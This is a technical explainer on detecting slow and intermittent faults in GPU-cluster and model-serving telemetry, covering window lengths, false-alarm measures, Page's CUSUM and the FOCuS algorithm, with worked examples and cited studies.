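# Detecting slow and intermittent anomalies in AI telemetry without a fixed window

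## Slow and intermittent anomalies, and how false alarms are counted

Anomaly detection in AI telemetry uses the measurements that a running system reports at regular intervals to decide whether something in it has gone wrong. The system may be a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) that trains a language model for weeks, or a finished model that answers users' requests. Many faults stop the job and leave an error message. With others, every component keeps working, but slightly worse than before or badly only now and then. The only evidence of such a fault is a shift in measurements that also vary when nothing is wrong. Much of the statistical theory for detecting these shifts comes from industrial quality control, where the same problem arises on production lines.

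### The streams and the shapes of fault

In each step of a training run, the GPUs process a batch of data, compute how far the model's predictions were off, and adjust its parameters. The loss measures the error, and the gradient norm measures the size of the correction that the error calls for. Step time is the duration of one step, and throughput is the amount of data the cluster processes per second. Engineers often restate throughput as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic rate that the job uses. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects loss, gradient norm and MFU from every job and also checks packet loss, GPU temperature and memory repairs every few seconds. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026), a monitoring system at Amazon, uses step time as the main signal and adds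 GPU clock frequency, power draw and network retransmissions. Sensor readings can explain a slowdown. In one of the *Guard* comparisons, a GPU at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz, compared with 1.93 GHz at 50°C.

A deployed model has its own telemetry streams, including latency (the time a user waits for an answer), error rate (the share of requests that fail), output length, and quality scores from users or automatic graders. Output length and quality scores describe the answers themselves, so they can change while latency and error rate stay the same, for instance when a model starts to cut its answers short.

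Each stream has a baseline, the level and spread of its readings while the system is healthy. The scatter around that level is noise. We measure the size of a fault in standard deviations of this noise, so a "shift of 2" moves the level by two standard deviations. The change-point is when the distribution of the stream changes. Real baselines are less steady than this. Wan and colleagues plot ten days of a job on 1,000 GPUs. Over that time the loss fell throughout, the MFU rose as engineers tuned the code, and there were 28 successive runs.

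The simplest fault is a lasting jump. Liu and colleagues report that when a GPU's network adapter fails, the communication library reroutes the traffic through a neighbour's adapter, and the job carries on without an error. Steps took 8.7 seconds until engineers repaired the path, and 8.4 seconds afterwards. The difference is under 4%, but it slows the whole job because all the GPUs wait for the slowest one at every step.

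A ramp has no such clean edge. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operating record of a 504-GPU cluster, follows one GPU whose memory kept replacing faulty rows with spares. The count of replaced rows rose slowly for weeks, then passed 200 within about a week, and ended at 254 after about 55 days. The driver never logged an error for it. Operators replaced the GPU only when the host machine no longer detected it.

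The third shape is a series of episodes that come and go. The fraction of time during which such a fault is active is its duty cycle. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tracing system at Tencent, describes a job on 4,096 GPUs in which step time repeatedly spiked to more than twice its expected value. The spikes wasted about 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of the job's compute. Numerical faults can also take this shape. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) studied hardware that intermittently returns wrong results without reporting an error, and found short spikes in loss and gradient norm. Some of these faults also had a lasting effect on the path the model's parameters took during training.

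Engineers call any of the three a fail-slow fault when the component still works but runs slower than it should. *Mycroft* (2025), a tracing tool for communication between GPUs, makes the same distinction, dividing such slowdowns into short-term fluctuations and long-term bottlenecks. Fail-slow faults are easy to overlook. Four of the 21 failures that Lablup identified were fail-slow, and because the cluster did not record throughput at each step, operators noticed slow machines only by comparing speeds between sessions.

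The same formal model describes both jumps and episodes. In *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023) assume that readings follow one distribution up to the change-point, a second distribution for the next N readings, and then the first again. If N is infinite, the change is a lasting jump. The model does not fit a ramp, because a ramp's distribution keeps changing.

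### Why one window length cannot serve

A crude rule flags a large change in a single reading. The ByteDance system, for example, treats a fivefold rise in loss or gradient norm as a sign of a fault. Such rules miss a rise in step time from 8.4 to 8.7 seconds, so detectors for small faults pool readings. The most familiar design compares the average of the last w readings, called the window, with the baseline.

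Pooling helps because the average of w independent readings scatters √w times less than a single reading does. A shift of d standard deviations that fills the window therefore has strength d√w, measured in standard deviations of the average. Suppose the detector raises an alarm at a strength of 5, which a healthy window exceeds about once in 3.5 million times if the noise is Gaussian. A shift of 0.2 then needs (5/0.2)² = 625 readings, and a shift of 2 needs (5/2)² = 6.25, so 7. At these lengths the expected strength only just reaches the alarm level, so the detector misses the shift about half the time. Reliable detection takes somewhat more readings.

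A window of 50 readings suits neither fault. When every reading in the window has the small shift, the strength is 0.2 × √50, or 1.4, which is below the alarm threshold of 5. Waiting longer does not help, because old readings drop out as fast as new ones arrive. The large shift triggers an alarm, but late. After k faulty readings, the other 50 − k in the window are still healthy, so the strength is 2k/√50, which passes 5 at the 18th faulty reading. The table gives the number of faulty readings at which the expected strength first reaches 5.

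| Window length | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 readings | never | never | 7 |
| 50 readings | never | 36 | 18 |
| 625 readings | 625 | 125 | 63 |
| Best length for that shift | 625 | 25 | 7 |

The size of the shift depends on the noise as much as on the fault, so an operator cannot choose the right window from the fault alone. For example, the broken adapter added 0.3 seconds to the step time. If healthy step times have a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds, that is a shift of 2 standard deviations, which takes seven steps, or about a minute of training, to detect. If the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds, the shift is 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting the same fault takes 625 steps, or an hour and a half.

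Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison on simulated data in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*. A window of 50 quickly detected a shift of 1 that came after 1,000 healthy readings. When the shift was only 0.2, the window did not detect it in the remaining 1,000 readings. They also tested a statistic that sums everything since monitoring began. It performed poorly on the larger shift when they added 8,000 healthy readings before it, because the extra healthy readings diluted the evidence.

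To find the shift of 0.2 with 50 readings, the alarm level would have to come down to about 1.4, and roughly one healthy window in 13 would then raise a false alarm. Lengthening the window instead delays the detection of larger shifts. In the third row of the table, the window just long enough to find the small shift takes nine times as long as necessary to find the large one.

Choosing a window length is harder when a fault comes in episodes. If a fault of size 2 lasts ten readings, a window of 7 fits inside the episode and reaches a strength of 5.3. A window of 50 mixes the ten faulty readings with forty normal ones and reaches 2.8, and a window of 625 reaches 0.8. But if the fault recurs with a duty cycle of 10%, the long window covers several episodes, and over 625 readings the fault looks like a lasting shift of 0.2. The best window for an intermittent fault may be as long as one episode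 or as long as many, depending on how strong the episodes are and how often they return.

When a fault grows steadily, the best window length keeps changing. If a stream drifts upwards by a thousandth of a standard deviation per reading, a fixed window of 50 readings reaches the alarm level after about 730 readings. The best window at each moment covers the latest two-thirds of the time since the drift began, and using it reaches the alarm level after about 440 readings.

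All of this assumes that the baseline is known exactly. Romano and colleagues point out that operators usually estimate it by averaging training data, and that the error in this estimate most impairs detection of the smallest faults. With a baseline estimated from 1,000 readings, the strength of the 0.2 shift in a window of 625 falls from 5 to 3.9, because the baseline's uncertainty is nearly as large as the window's. Detectors for slow faults therefore need a long record of healthy operation as well as a long window.

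### Detection delay and the counting of false alarms

Every detector trades detection delay against false alarms. The delay is the number of readings, or the time, between the start of a fault and the alarm. It varies with the noise and with the state of the detector when the fault begins, so theorists usually quote the expected delay in the worst case. Sokolov and colleagues describe two common versions of this measure. Gary Lorden's 1971 criterion assumes the worst start time and the most unfavourable readings before it. Moshe Pollak's 1985 criterion also assumes the worst start time but averages over the earlier readings, so it is less pessimistic.

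Expected delay suits a lasting jump, where an alarm always comes eventually and only its timing varies. It can mislead when the anomaly is temporary. Sokolov and colleagues distinguish faults that are still worth finding after they end, such as a spell of pollution, from threats that make a late alarm worthless. For such threats, they count any alarm after the deadline as a miss and rank detectors by the probability of an alarm while the fault lasts. A late alarm is still useful to an operator who only wants to know that a machine malfunctions from time to time, but not to one who must stop a corrupted update before it enters the model.

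False alarms can also be measured in more than one way. The most common measure is the average run length (ARL), the expected number of readings before a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Another is the probability of ever raising a false alarm if the detector runs forever on healthy data. A constant alarm level can achieve any desired ARL, but on an endless stream of independent Gaussian readings it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. To keep the probability of ever raising one below, say, 5%, the alarm level has to rise as readings accumulate, as Romano and colleagues note. A fault late in a long run must then produce more evidence than the same fault would have needed at the start, which is a drawback for a service meant to run for years. Romano and colleagues keep the level constant and set it for an ARL of one million readings.

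The third measure, the local false-alarm probability, is closest to what an operator wants to know. It is the chance of a false alarm in the next m readings, given none so far, at the moment when that chance is highest. If T is the time of the first alarm on healthy data, the measure is the largest value of P(T ≤ ℓ + m given T > ℓ) over all moments ℓ. Without the condition that no alarm has occurred yet, the probability of a first alarm during a particular day next year would be tiny because the first alarm has very probably happened already. The worst moment differs between detectors. In simulations by Sokolov and colleagues, a plain moving-average detector was most prone to a false alarm when its window had just filled. A CUSUM, which adds up evidence and restarts from zero whenever the sum turns negative, reached its highest risk after a few dozen readings and stayed there.

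A long ARL does not by itself limit this probability. Sokolov and colleagues prove this with a contrived detector that ignores the first γ readings, then raises an alarm at each later reading with probability r. Its ARL exceeds γ. But if γ is a million and r is one half, the chance of a false alarm within the ten readings after the millionth is 99.9%.

Nobody would install that detector, but ordinary calibration can produce a milder version of it. *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions* (2025), a statistics paper on control charts, studies alarm limits estimated from a finite sample of healthy data. Because every later reading is compared with the same slightly wrong limit, false alarms at different times depend on one another, even when the readings do not. The paper also shows that this effect fades as the calibration sample grows.

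A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all streams have a limit that gives a false alarm every 10,000 readings on average, and the other half have one that gives a false alarm every 1,990,000. The average across all streams is one million readings. At one reading every 10 seconds, a stream produces 8,640 readings a day, and a stream picked at random has a 29% chance of a false alarm on its first day. If every stream averaged one false alarm per million readings, the chance would be 0.9%.

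The implication does hold in the other direction. If the local false-alarm probability over m readings is at most a, then the ARL is at least 1 + m(1 − a)/a, whatever the detector. To pass from an ARL to a local probability one needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the usual one is that alarm times are roughly geometric. This means that on healthy data each new reading carries the same small chance ρ of an alarm, regardless of how long the detector has been running. The ARL is then 1/ρ, the chance of no alarm in m readings is (1 − ρ)^m, and eliminating ρ gives

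ARL = 1 / (1 − (1 − a)^(1/m)).

For a 1% chance of a false alarm per day at 8,640 readings a day, the formula requires an ARL of about 860,000 readings, or 100 days. The general bound gives about 855,000, so a detector with geometric alarm times is close to the minimum. Geometric waiting times also vary widely. With an ARL of 116 days, the chance of a false alarm in the first 12 days is 10%, and half of all first alarms come within 80 days.

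The assumption is exact for a few detectors, including the Shewhart chart, which judges each reading on its own. For several others it becomes accurate as the ARL grows, and *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* concludes that for these detectors the ARL fully describes the false-alarm rate. Sokolov and colleagues checked the conversion for a CUSUM on independent Gaussian readings. For local probabilities from about one in ten down to one in ten thousand, the error was between 1% and 12% of the true value.

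The geometric approximation is weakest for slow faults. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) computes exact run lengths for the generalized Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible start time. With an average run length (ARL) of only 100 readings, the distribution was already close to geometric for detectors tuned to a shift of 0.5 or 1, but far from it for those tuned to 0.1 or 0.01. In a further comparison, the distribution for 0.1 was almost geometric, but the one for 0.01 still was not. For a detector tuned to very faint drift, it is therefore safer to simulate the daily false-alarm probability than to convert it from the ARL.

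### From one stream to a fleet

An ARL of one million readings is safe for a single stream, since at one reading every 10 seconds it means about 116 days between false alarms on average. A large cluster has thousands of streams. If 10,000 streams each have that ARL and each restarts after an alarm, the fleet produces a false alarm every 100 reading intervals on average, which is about every 17 minutes, or 86 times a day. This average holds even when the streams move together, because expected counts still add up. Dependence changes the timing of the alarms, since a shared disturbance sets off many at once, with longer quiet spells in between.

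The monitoring system on the Lablup cluster took readings every 30 seconds from 63 machines. It recorded about 751 metrics, and the engineers used about 305 of them to analyse failures. If each of those 305 produced one stream per machine, there would be about 19,000 streams. Detectors with an ARL of a million readings would then raise about 3,000 false alarms over the 55 days of records, during which the cluster had 21 failures.

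Reducing the 10,000-stream fleet to one false alarm a day would require an ARL of 86 million readings, or 27 years, for each stream. In Gaussian noise, this slows detection surprisingly little. Raising the alarm level from 5 to 5.8 makes a healthy window about 86 times less likely to cross it, while the window needed to detect a shift of 0.2 grows only from 625 readings to 841. This works because the tails of a Gaussian distribution fall off so quickly. In a stream with more frequent outliers, the same increase in the alarm level would prevent fewer false alarms.

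Checking that a detector meets such a target takes a lot of healthy data. *TrainSDC* (2026), a detector for silent data corruption, raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps on two small language models, or 0.061% per step. That corresponds to an ARL of about 1,600 steps, but an estimate based on one event is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 300 to 64,000. Showing an ARL of at least a million with the same confidence takes about three million healthy readings without any alarm. One stream read every 10 seconds would take almost a year to produce that many, while ten thousand streams would take 50 minutes, provided that they behave alike and that the detector's false alarm rate does not rise as it runs.

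When faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Wan and colleagues recorded 442 declines in MFU among 778,135 training jobs, about one in 1,760. A detector that caught all 442 but also raised a false alarm in 1% of the other jobs would produce nearly 7,800 false alarms, so about 19 in 20 of its alarms would be false.

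## CUSUM detectors that test every window length at once

An operator who does not know how large a fault will be cannot choose the right window in advance, but a detector can try every window length. After each reading, it computes the strength of every window that ends there and raises an alarm if the largest strength passes the alarm level. Done directly, this takes more computation with every reading. The solution starts from a recursion that Ewan Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. This recursion seems to have no window at all.

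### Page's recursion

Page's CUSUM needs a baseline and a guess at the size of the fault. Let x be a reading measured from the baseline in standard deviations, so that healthy readings average 0 and have a spread of 1. Let m be the expected shift. After each reading the detector updates a single number Q:

Q = max(0, Q + m(x − m/2)),

where the Q on the right is the previous value.

The term m(x − m/2) is the evidence from the new reading that the mean has shifted from 0 to m. If the noise is Gaussian, this term equals the logarithm of the ratio of the reading's probability when the mean is m to its probability when the mean is 0. (All logarithms here are natural.) The evidence is positive when x is above m/2, and therefore closer to m than to 0, and negative when x is below m/2. The factor m makes the evidence weaker when m is small, because readings are distributed almost the same way before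 and after a small shift.

Taking the maximum with 0 resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative. A negative total means that the readings since the last restart fit the baseline better than the shift, so including them would only reduce the evidence for a change that begins now. Q is therefore always the evidence summed from the start time that gives the largest total, and the detector never has to revisit old readings to find it. On healthy data, Q loses m²/2 per reading on average and keeps falling back to zero. After a shift of exactly m, it gains m²/2 per reading on average. The detector raises an alarm when Q reaches a threshold λ. To detect falls as well as rises, the operator runs a second copy with −m in place of m.

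If the guess is right, the CUSUM has the smallest expected delay under Lorden's worst-case criterion of any detector with the same ARL. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) sets out this classical result and gives a rule for the threshold. Setting λ = log γ guarantees an ARL of at least γ, and the delay is then about 2 log γ / m². For an ARL of one million, that is about 690 readings when the shift is 0.2 and 7 when it is 2. Both results assume that the operator knows the distribution of the readings before and after the change.

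### The window hidden in the assumed shift

The guess m also determines how many readings the detector pools. After a shift of exactly m, Q takes about 2λ/m² readings to reach the threshold. With λ = 12.5, this is 625 readings for m = 0.2, 25 for m = 1 and 7 for m = 2. These counts match the best fixed window lengths for the same three shifts at an alarm level of 5.

The next table gives the average delay when the guess is wrong, calculated with David Siegmund's standard approximation for CUSUM run lengths, again with λ = 12.5. By the same approximation, all three detectors average more than a million readings between false alarms.

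| Assumed shift m | Readings pooled (2λ/m²) | Delay for a true shift of 0.2 | Delay for a true shift of 1 | Delay for a true shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 625 | 590 | 70 | 33 |
| 1 | 25 | 20,000 | 25 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 110,000 | 55 | 7 |

Guessing the shift size too low does less harm than guessing it too high. The CUSUM set for a shift of 0.2 finds a shift of 2 in 33 readings, about half the 63 that a fixed window of 625 needs, because it has restarted recently and its sum includes few healthy readings. A guess that is too high can make the detector useless, because when the true shift is below m/2, the evidence is negative on average even during the fault and Q keeps returning to zero. Romano and colleagues warn that a CUSUM can have almost no power against changes smaller than half the assumed size.

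The connection with windows becomes exact when we compare alarm limits. Statisticians call the fixed-window detector a moving sum, or MOSUM: it adds up the last w readings and divides by √w. A CUSUM also works with sums of recent readings. It raises an alarm when, for some w, the last w readings add up to at least

λ/m + mw/2.

Plotted against w, this limit is a straight line. A detector that tried every window, with an alarm level of √(2λ) for the strength, would instead require a sum of at least

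√(2λw),

which is a curve. The line touches the curve at w = 2λ/m² and lies above it everywhere else. For m = 1 and λ = 12.5, both limits are 25 at a window of 25 readings. At 625 readings the curve requires a sum of 125, which is what a shift of 0.2 produces on average, but the line requires 325.

The two limits stay close near the point where they touch. At 50 readings, twice the ideal length, the line is at 37.5 and the curve is at 35.4. Each CUSUM therefore covers a range of window lengths around its ideal length, rather than the single length that a moving sum covers.

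### Searching over shifts is the same as searching over windows

If an operator could run a CUSUM for every possible m, the lines would trace out the whole curve, and the CUSUMs together would raise an alarm exactly when the search over all windows did.

The proof is short. Take any window of w readings and call their sum s. Their evidence for a shift m is ms − wm²/2, which is largest when m equals s/w, the window's own average. At that m the evidence is s²/(2w), or half the square of the moving sum s/√w. This is true of every window, so it is true of the best one:

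largest Q over all m = ½ × (largest moving sum over all w)².

Romano and colleagues call the largest moving sum the Page-CUSUM statistic. The statistic uses the absolute value of the moving sum, and m can be positive or negative. An operator only has to choose a threshold, not a shift or a window. The Page-CUSUM statistic is the simplest case of the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test, which compares "no change" with the best-fitting change over all start times and sizes.

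### How FOCuS finds the best window cheaply

To compute the statistic directly, a detector would store the running sum S of the stream after every reading. The sum of the last w readings is the latest running sum minus the one from w readings earlier, so each window's sum takes only one subtraction. But after n readings, the detector would have n windows to check and n running sums to store. By its millionth reading, it would have made about half a trillion checks.

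FOCuS, short for Functional Online CuSum, is the algorithm that Romano and colleagues designed to avoid this. It runs Page's recursion for all values of m together. If a fault began just after reading τ, the evidence for it after reading n is

m(Sₙ − S_τ) − (n − τ)m²/2.

This is a parabola in m that passes through the origin, and each start time has its own. Page's Q for a given m is the height of the highest parabola at that m. A new reading x adds m(x − m/2) to every existing parabola, so their order at any given m never changes. A start time whose parabola is not the highest at any m can therefore never become the highest later, and FOCuS deletes it without affecting any later result.

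On a plot of the running sum against time, the surviving start times are corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. For an upward shift, they are the corners on the hull's lower edge after which the edge rises. The readings just after each of these corners average more than the readings just before it, as one would expect where a rise begins. For a downward shift, the survivors are on the upper edge instead.

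FOCuS keeps a list of start times instead of redrawing the hull for each reading. For each start, it stores the time, the running sum at that time, and the smallest m for which that start is the best.

1. The algorithm adds the new reading to the running sum.
2. It creates an empty start after the current reading. No readings support this start yet, so its evidence is 0 for every m.
3. It takes the most recent of the older starts and computes its evidence at the smallest m for which that start was the best. If the result is zero or less, the empty start is at least as good wherever the older one used to win. The algorithm deletes the older start and repeats the test on the one before it. It stops at the first start that survives, because all earlier ones then survive too.
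4. It computes (Sₙ − S_τ)²/(2(n − τ)) for each start on the list and raises an alarm if any result reaches λ.

An example with five readings is small enough to work through by hand. The baseline is 0, the spread is 1, and the readings are 0.2, −0.5, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.4. In the table, start 0 means a fault that begins before the first reading, and start 2 means one that begins after reading 2. The list covers only upward shifts.

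| Reading | Value | Running sum | Starts on the list | Starts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0, 1 | none |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2, 3 | none |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2, 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2, 4, 5 | none |

Reading 2 eliminates both earlier starts because the readings since each of them now add up to less than zero, which is evidence against any upward shift. Reading 4 eliminates start 3 because, for every m, either start 2 or start 4 is now better. Start 2 is better when m is below 2.2 because it also includes reading 3, whose evidence m(1.1 − m/2) is then positive. Start 4, which has no readings yet, is better when m is above 1.4 because it leaves out reading 4, whose evidence m(0.7 − m/2) is then negative.

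After reading 5, a direct search would compute half the squared moving sum for all five windows, giving 0.98 for the last reading alone, 1.103 for the last two, 1.707 for the last three, 0.911 for the last four and 0.841 for all five. FOCuS evaluates only start 2 and start 4, since start 5 is still empty. Start 2 gives 3.2²/(2 × 3) = 1.707, and start 4 gives 1.4²/2 = 0.98. FOCuS therefore finds the same best window, the last three readings, with two evaluations instead of five. The corresponding shift is the average of those readings, 1.07. There is no alarm, since 1.707 is far below a threshold of 12.5.

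The saving is much larger over a long stream. Romano and colleagues prove that, on healthy data, the expected number of starts on the list for one direction of change is at most log(n) + 1, which is less than 15 for a million readings. In their simulations the number was about 8, because only about half the corners have a climbing string after them. If the stream contains one undetected change, the bound is 2(log(n/2) + 1), or about 28. Step 3 takes even less computation, averaging no more than two comparisons per reading, because each start joins the list once and leaves it at most once.

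The theorem holds for any continuous noise distribution but requires independent readings. When readings depend on one another, FOCuS still finds the exact maximum, although its list may be longer. A rising trend also lengthens the list, and in a stream that climbed steadily without noise, every start would be a corner. Romano and colleagues suggest that an unusually long list could serve as a backup sign of a change.

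Over 55 days, each of the roughly 19,000 possible streams on the Lablup cluster would produce about 158,000 readings. Storing every running sum as an eight-byte number would take about 24 gigabytes across all streams, while storing lists of 26 starts per stream, enough for both directions, would take about 12 megabytes.

Lorden proposed an earlier shortcut in 1971. The operator chooses the smallest shift worth detecting and runs a CUSUM for it, and the detector tests only the start times since that CUSUM last returned to zero. Romano and colleagues found that, over a million readings, this took less computation than FOCuS only when the smallest shift was about 0.5 or more. The CUSUM returns to zero less often for smaller shifts, so the method needs the most computation for the slowest faults. The amount of computation also varies between readings, and even with a minimum shift of 0.8, a single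 reading could require more than 100 evaluations.

### Simulated delays

An operator could also run a few CUSUMs with different values of m, or a few moving sums with different windows. Romano and colleagues compared these options with FOCuS on independent Gaussian readings with a known baseline. They ran the CUSUMs on grids of 10 and 20 geometrically spaced shift sizes, and the moving sums with 20 geometrically spaced windows suited to the shifts in the larger grid. For each method, they ran 100 healthy streams of two million readings and chose the threshold that gave an ARL of one million. They then added an upward shift to the same streams after 100,000 readings and measured the detection delay for many shift sizes.

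When the true shift matched one of the 10 grid values, the grid detected it slightly sooner than FOCuS. The grid tests fewer shift sizes, so its largest test statistic on healthy data tends to be smaller, and it can use a lower threshold. FOCuS was faster for shifts between grid values, sometimes substantially, and its advantage was greatest for shifts below the smallest grid value or above the largest. With 20 grid values, the pattern was the same but the differences were small.

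The moving sums were noticeably worse than every other method, even though there were 20 of them. The alarm limits above may explain why. For a shift of 0.8, the ideal window is 40 readings. A CUSUM with m = 1, growing at its average rate, reaches a threshold of 12.5 after 42 readings. The expected strength of a moving sum over 25 readings, the ideal length for a shift of 1, never exceeds 4. The operator then has to wait for the next longer window to collect enough faulty readings.

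A grid of 20 CUSUMs is therefore a reasonable substitute for FOCuS if the operator can name the range of likely shifts, but slow faults are the most likely to fall below that range. The comparison is limited because the same researchers designed FOCuS and ran the tests, and they used ideal noise. With a hundred streams, they could also estimate ARL only to within about 20%, but this error has little effect on the threshold because ARL grows exponentially with it.

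### When the baseline is unknown

So far the detector has known the baseline exactly. The full GLR test estimates it from the same stream. For a possible change after τ of the n readings so far, the test compares the average of the first τ readings with the average of the rest. The strength of the change is

(difference between the two averages) × √(τ(n − τ)/n),

and the test takes the largest strength over all values of τ. Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020), in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, proved that the delay of this test is close to the shortest that any method can guarantee. The proof covers independent readings whose extremes are no more frequent than those of Gaussian noise, and it does not need their exact distribution.

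The exact algorithm of Yu and colleagues checked every start time, and they wrote that they did not expect to see a well-founded method whose total computation grew only in proportion to the number of readings. FOCuS comes within a logarithmic factor of that. The version for an unknown baseline keeps all the corners, including those where the string descends, so its list is about twice as long. In timings by Romano and colleagues, it was as fast as Yu and colleagues' algorithm up to about 100 readings and faster beyond that. It processed a million readings in under a second on an ordinary computer.

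The GLR test helps most when there is little training data. If the operator estimates the baseline from N healthy readings and then leaves it fixed, the estimate is typically wrong by 1/√N standard deviations. This error has the same effect as a small permanent shift. Its strength over n readings is √(n/N), which reaches 5 when n = 25N. With 1,000 training readings, a search over all windows would typically raise a false alarm, or come close to one, after about 25,000 readings. The operator has to raise the threshold to prevent this. The GLR test avoids the problem because its estimate of the baseline improves as healthy readings accumulate.

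Romano and colleagues measured the effect with training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 readings, a change after 100,000 further readings, and an ARL of one million. The GLR version detected the change much faster than a fixed baseline estimated from a small training set. With 100,000 training readings, the fixed baseline was better for very small shifts, and the GLR version was slightly better for larger ones.

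Very small shifts are hard to detect with the GLR test because its expected strength is limited by τ, the number of healthy readings before the shift. As a fault continues, n grows but τ does not, so τ(n − τ)/n approaches τ. The expected strength for a shift of size d therefore stays below d√τ, however long the shift lasts. If a shift of 0.2 begins after 400 healthy readings, its expected strength stays below 0.2 × √400 = 4, and an alarm at level 5 would occur only if noise raised the statistic further. For the expected strength to exceed 5, the shift must begin after more than 625 healthy readings. A shift of 0.05 must begin after more than 10,000, which take 28 hours to collect at one reading every 10 seconds.

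The guarantee from Yu and colleagues has the same limit. It requires the number of healthy readings times the squared shift to exceed a constant times log(τ/α), where α is the probability of ever raising a false alarm. For streams with several changes, they prove that no method can reliably locate the changes without a condition of this kind. An early fault is hard to find because the detector has too few healthy readings to compare with the faulty ones. A GPU that is slow from the first step of a run produces no change, so the operator needs a baseline from elsewhere to find it, such as an earlier run or other machines that do the same work.

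### Limiting the memory

A long-running service may need a fixed limit on memory and computing time. FOCuS keeps a short list on average, but the list can grow long in a particular stream. Romano and colleagues suggest choosing a set of shift sizes in advance and evaluating only the starts that are best for at least one of them. The resulting statistic is never smaller than the largest value from CUSUMs with the same shift sizes. In their simulations, a version with 10 shift sizes needed the same threshold as full FOCuS and had nearly the same delays.

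The window-limited GLR test, an older method, considers only start times within the last w readings. It still tests every window up to that length, so it finds large shifts as quickly as a test without this limit, but it cannot detect small shifts that need more than w readings. It has to check up to w start times after each reading, unless it uses something like the FOCuS list. Xie and colleagues note that w must be at least as long as the detection delay, which makes the method computationally demanding for slow faults.

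Their own window-limited CUSUM instead uses the window to estimate the shift. It puts the estimate from the previous w readings into Page's recursion as m, then applies the recursion to the next reading. Because the estimate never includes the reading being tested, the threshold log γ still guarantees an ARL of at least γ. Each update needs only the window and the previous value of Q. The name can be confusing because other researchers have used "window-limited CUSUM" for a search over recent start times with a known shift.

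The drawback is a less accurate value of m. For a Gaussian shift of size d, the average evidence per reading falls from d²/2 to about d²/2 − 1/(2w). The window must therefore be longer than 1/d² for Q to grow, which means more than 25 readings for a shift of 0.2. For that shift, with a window of 150 and an ARL of one million, the formula gives a delay of about 980 readings, including the initial wait to fill the window, compared with about 690 for a CUSUM with the correct m. The proofs also require the operator to exclude shifts close to zero; one of the paper's examples allows only shifts of at least 0.5. To avoid choosing w, Xie and colleagues propose running several window lengths in parallel.

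*A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (Moen, 2025) describes a detector that covers the whole history but tests only some of the possible start times, which are close together in the recent past and further apart further back. The stored start times stay fixed, and the detector drops some of them as they age. After 11 readings, for example, it keeps starts 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. At reading 12, it drops start 8 and adds start 11. Testing starts 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on readings ago would be simpler, but those positions move forward with each reading, so the detector would have to keep every running sum in case it needed one later.

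The grid never contains more than 3 log(n) start times, or 41 after a million readings. FOCuS usually keeps fewer, but Moen's limit holds for every stream, not just on average. For any fault that has lasted no longer than half the stream, the grid contains a window that lies entirely inside the fault and covers at least half of it. If the baseline is well known, that window's expected strength is at least 71% of the maximum, so in the worst case detection takes about twice as many readings. Moen reports a modest loss in simulations. The method also works with test statistics that FOCuS does not cover, including tests for a change in how several streams vary together.

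### Software and thresholds

*focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes R and Python packages for FOCuS that appeared in July 2026, so operators do not have to program it themselves. The two packages share C++ code and give identical results. One function adds a reading and updates the list of start times, and another computes the test statistic from the list, so a user can apply several noise models to one stored list. The packages also handle counts and groups of streams, and they include non-parametric and autoregressive detectors for data that do not fit the Gaussian model.

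The introductory example shows how much delays vary. It simulates 100 healthy readings followed by a shift of 1, with an alarm level equivalent to a strength of about 4.5. The expected strength reaches that level 25 readings after the change. The alarm came 41 readings after the change in the R example and 17 readings after it in the Python example, which used different random numbers.

An optional setting discards start times whose apparent shift is below a chosen size. In one demonstration, two short anomalies occur on a baseline that slowly rises and falls by 0.8 standard deviations. The statistic reacts to the slow movement unless the setting is on, in which case only the anomalies stand out. The setting is useful when slow movement is harmless, but it would also hide a slow fault of the same size.

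The user still has to choose the threshold, and Romano, Ward and colleagues recommend doing this by simulation. They generate 500 healthy streams of 100,000 Gaussian readings, record the largest value of the statistic in each, and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of these maxima exceed. For upward changes with an unknown baseline, the threshold is 31.2. The packages report the square of the strength, so this corresponds to a strength of 5.6.

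By a rough estimate, searching every window takes about 50% more readings to detect a shift of 0.2 than using a single window of the ideal length. With the same 1% risk, the single window could use an alarm level of about 4.6 and would detect the shift in about 520 readings, compared with about 780 for the full search.

Thresholds from mathematical proofs are much higher. For a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the formula of Yu and colleagues gives a threshold strength of about 18.5 by the 100,000th Gaussian reading. The formula covers an endless stream and a wide class of noise distributions, but detection at 18.5 takes about 11 times as many readings as at 5.6. Yu and colleagues advise calibrating the threshold by simulation, using data from before any change.

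## Scan statistics over all start and end points

The CUSUM and related methods test only windows that end at the latest reading. An operator who reviews a stored stretch of telemetry can also test windows that ended hours or weeks ago. A scan statistic is the largest value of a test statistic over many windows in such a stretch.

### From event counts to variable windows

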